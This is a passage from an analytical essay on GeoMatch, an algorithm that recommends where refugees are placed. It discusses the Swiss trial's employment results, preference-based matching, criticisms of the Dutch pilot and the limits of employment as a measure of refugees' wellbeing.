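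Each group had the same quota for each canton, so GeoMatch could succeed only by matching people to places better, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

The analysis covers 2,000 cases. Adults in the comparison group had a job in 22.3 per cent of the months in their first three years. A GeoMatch recommendation raised this by 2.19 percentage points, or a little over three extra weeks of work. Officers followed the recommendation on their screen 97 per cent of the time. But the random procedure sometimes picked the same canton as GeoMatch would have, so receiving GeoMatch's recommendation raised the share of cases placed in that canton by only 88 percentage points. Dividing 2.19 by 0.88, as with the Indian housing lottery, gives an effect of 2.5 percentage points for being placed in the canton GeoMatch chose.

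The table shows both effects in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Year of placement | Cases | Effect of a recommendation | Effect of placement there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) | 2.5 (0.05 to 4.9) |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 2.7 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.1 (0.4 to 5.8) |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) | 4.6 (1.4 to 7.8) |

People placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no clear benefit. The developers blame the pandemic, which closed the restaurants and hotels where many refugees find their first job and made the older records less useful for prediction. This explanation is plausible, and the developers had warned of the problem in advance, but they hadn't planned to compare years. They don't report separate effects for women, families or particular nationalities, so some groups could have gained nothing without it showing in the average.

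The interval for the overall result only just excludes zero, and it included zero when the developers counted individual adults instead of cases. The developers also evaluated their own system. But they registered their main analysis before they received the employment records, and the benefit grew with time. By the end of the third year, 47.7 per cent of cases in the comparison group had an adult in work, and a GeoMatch recommendation added 5.2 percentage points. The gain for individuals was 4.6 points, less than half of the 11 that the 2018 backtest had predicted. The winner's curse may explain part of the gap, but the trial also had stricter quotas and used fewer facts about each person.

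Bansak and colleagues also measured how stable people's jobs were. A recommendation made it 5.6 percentage points more likely that someone in the case held a single job for at least six months, and 4.5 points more likely that someone had an open-ended contract after three years. It had no detectable effect on how many people moved to another canton or apparently left Switzerland. The register didn't include wages, and the trial didn't measure health, happiness, friendships or whether people liked where they lived.

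Tracking whether refugees move is a poor substitute for asking them about their placement. Only 5.4 per cent of cases in the comparison group had anyone living outside their first canton during the three years, but Swiss law restricts such moves. The women in Ahmedabad could show what they thought of their new houses by leaving, but a lonely refugee in Switzerland may have to stay.

### Relatives, friends and compatriots

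Close relatives affect a refugee's placement mainly before the algorithm runs. In the American backtest, the developers set aside people whom officials place near family or other ties, and optimised placement only for the rest, called "free" cases. The Swiss trial likewise excluded anyone whom the law required officials to place in a particular canton. Swiss law makes narrow exceptions to the usual distribution for close family, health needs and unaccompanied minors. Only about a third of adults in the fast-track asylum procedure were free cases. Officers could override the algorithm's recommendation for a free case. They rarely did, but many of the overrides were for family or medical reasons.

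The Swiss calculation includes neither a free case's friends nor the refugee's own wishes. Officials normally allocate people based on their files, without meeting them.

The algorithm accounts for compatriots only indirectly, through nationality and native language. Its predictions could in principle reflect that Afghans find work more easily where other Afghans live, but Swiss rules spread the main nationalities across the cantons in fixed proportions, which largely prevents the algorithm from using this information. Even without the rules, compatriots would count only if they helped a refugee find work. Earlier Swiss research found that placement in a canton with 10 per cent more compatriots raised the chance of employment after three years by only 0.3 percentage points. A system that scores only employment would therefore give compatriots little weight, however much they mattered to a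 refugee who wanted to speak her own language in the evenings.

### Following wishes above a minimum

Governments could ask refugees where they want to live. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a way to use the answers while keeping the average chance of employment at or above a minimum that officials set. Families rank the locations, and the software puts the families in a random order. Each family in turn gets its highest-ranked location that has room and still allows the remaining families to be placed so that the average meets the minimum.

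Families don't have to rank every location. If none of the locations a family ranked is possible, the family waits until the end, when the software places all waiting families to maximise employment.

Suppose the Karimis want Weston, where their friends live, and the Demirs want Easton, where they have a cousin. If both get their wish, the average chance of employment is 40 per cent, which a minimum of 40 allows. If officials set the minimum at 50, the Karimis can't have Weston even if they choose first, because the Demirs would then have to go to Easton and the average would be too low. Each family goes to the town the other wanted, and the average is 52.5 per cent. The Karimis have given up living near their friends to improve the Demirs' prospects, and the Demirs have given up living near their cousin to improve their own, although they had said they would rather have the cousin.

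Under this procedure, no family can get a place it prefers by lying about its ranking, and any other assignment that meets the minimum and suits one family better would suit another worse. The first guarantee may fail if families leave places unranked because they know nothing about them, as a family choosing between forty American cities might well do.

Acharya and colleagues tested the procedure on the records of 561 families who came to the United States in 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from which places similar refugees had stayed in or left. A family's inferred ranking of places was almost unrelated to its chances of employment there (average correlation 0.03). Families also tended to want the same places (correlation 0.67), so many would have been disappointed however low the minimum was.

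When families' wishes mostly decided the placements, the average predicted chance of employment was 41 per cent. Officials could raise it only by giving fewer families one of their top three choices. The 2018 backtest of arrivals in the same quarter put employment at 34 per cent under the real placements and 48 per cent under those best for employment. Those figures average over people instead of families, but they suggest that following families' wishes would have given up only part of the possible gain. This is partly because the researchers counted only each family's top ten locations and used predicted employment to place any family that couldn't have one of them.

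Moving away is imperfect evidence of what someone wants, since a family that dislikes its city may not be able to afford to leave. Acharya and colleagues suggest telling families their chances of employment in each place before they choose. That would bring their rankings closer to informed preferences, particularly if they also learned where their friends and compatriots lived.

### The Dutch pilot

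The Dutch reception agency began its GeoMatch project in 2021, and it had reached a trial phase by 2025. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined the project with help from journalists at Follow the Money. They used freedom-of-information requests to obtain 35 documents, including technical documentation, project plans and audits.

Dutch staff interview refugees before recommending a region. They treat first-degree relatives, medical advice and job opportunities as "hard" criteria, and wider family or regional ties as a "soft" one. In the pilot, GeoMatch then gives staff three suggestions, and they can add up to three of their own. A different official makes the final choice.

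Alajak and colleagues are concerned that refugees can hardly contest the result. The agency and the developers agreed not to show staff which facts about a person led to a suggestion, so staff can't challenge or explain the reasoning. Refugees have no direct say in the final choice, and the official can overrule a request they make because of family or community ties. The agency says on its website that a computer estimates people's chances of finding work, but gives little detail about how, or about whether anyone can opt out.

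This seems the most serious of their criticisms. A woman who wants to live near her aunt can mention the aunt at her interview. If the official then sends her elsewhere because of a prediction, she can't point out a mistake in it, since nobody she deals with knows what it was based on.

They also object to how the Dutch version defines success, which is having any job at any time in the first year, even for a single day. The developers excluded people who had moved to another region from the data, because it is hard to tell which region to credit for a later job. This exclusion makes sense for predicting employment alone, but about a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, and their moves are some of the best evidence of which placements people disliked.

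Alajak and colleagues also argue that GeoMatch risks discrimination, because age, sex and country of origin influence its predictions more than work experience does. They expect it to send people with poor prospects to regions where earlier refugees struggled. The documents support the claim about what influences the predictions, but they don't show where different groups ended up. Maximising a total can also send people with poor prospects to the better place. GeoMatch sends the Demirs to the better town, although their prospects are worse than the Karimis' in both towns. Interviews with refugees or caseworkers might have shown how the system affects people in practice, but the study relied only on documents.

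### The developers' case

GeoMatch's developers can reply that officials assign refugees anyway, often with little regard to fit. American placement officers chose a city before people arrived, without interviewing them, and mainly according to which local office had room. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* describes how staff at one agency, Global Refuge, used to tally placements by hand. In Switzerland, placement was close to random. Refugees in these two countries lose very little influence when an algorithm suggests the placement. The reply is weaker in the Netherlands, where staff were already asking people about their work and families.

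The developers also think that work leads to other benefits. The Immigration Policy Lab, the group behind GeoMatch, illustrates this with two imaginary Iraqi refugees. Ammar finds a construction job in Fort Lauderdale, where his crew help him settle in and learn English, while Zamir goes to Denver and can't find work. Stanford University's *Open Question* likewise says that work can be crucial for integration. Someone who spends every day with colleagues may well make friends sooner than someone who spends it alone in a flat. But the local Muslim community also welcomes Ammar, which may have nothing to do with his job. The Swiss trial could have tested the idea by asking people about their friends.

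### Employment as a proxy

The trial shows that a system optimising a proxy can modestly improve that proxy in real use, at little cost. It doesn't show whether people's lives went better. The developers estimate a net benefit of about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult, but this counts only what the government saves in support and collects in taxes and contributions. The refugees would presumably also count their wages as a benefit, and some would count living far from a friend as a loss.

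Leaving friendship out of the score doesn't necessarily mean that GeoMatch harms it. It would if the places with suitable jobs tended to be places where refugees knew nobody. The near-zero correlation in the American data suggests that, on average, the best places for work are neither more nor less welcome to refugees than other places. If so, GeoMatch is about as bad for friendship as random placement. Under the old Swiss system, which sent about 6 per cent of cases to Geneva, a refugee with a friend there had little chance of joining him. Asking her about the friend would help much more than returning to random placement.

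The trial provides much less evidence about people who still have a home. These refugees had lost their houses and neighbours before Swiss officials considered their cases. The trial compared one unfamiliar canton with another, so it couldn't measure the harm of taking someone away from a place they loved. For Anna, the alternative to the flat is her own house with her sister next door. GeoMatch would have no basis for choosing between the two homes, because she is 72 and isn't looking for work in either city. A refugee who has lived in Bern for ten years and sings in a choir there is now in much the same position as Anna. Even if an algorithm chose his first canton well, that wouldn't be a reason to let it choose another for him.
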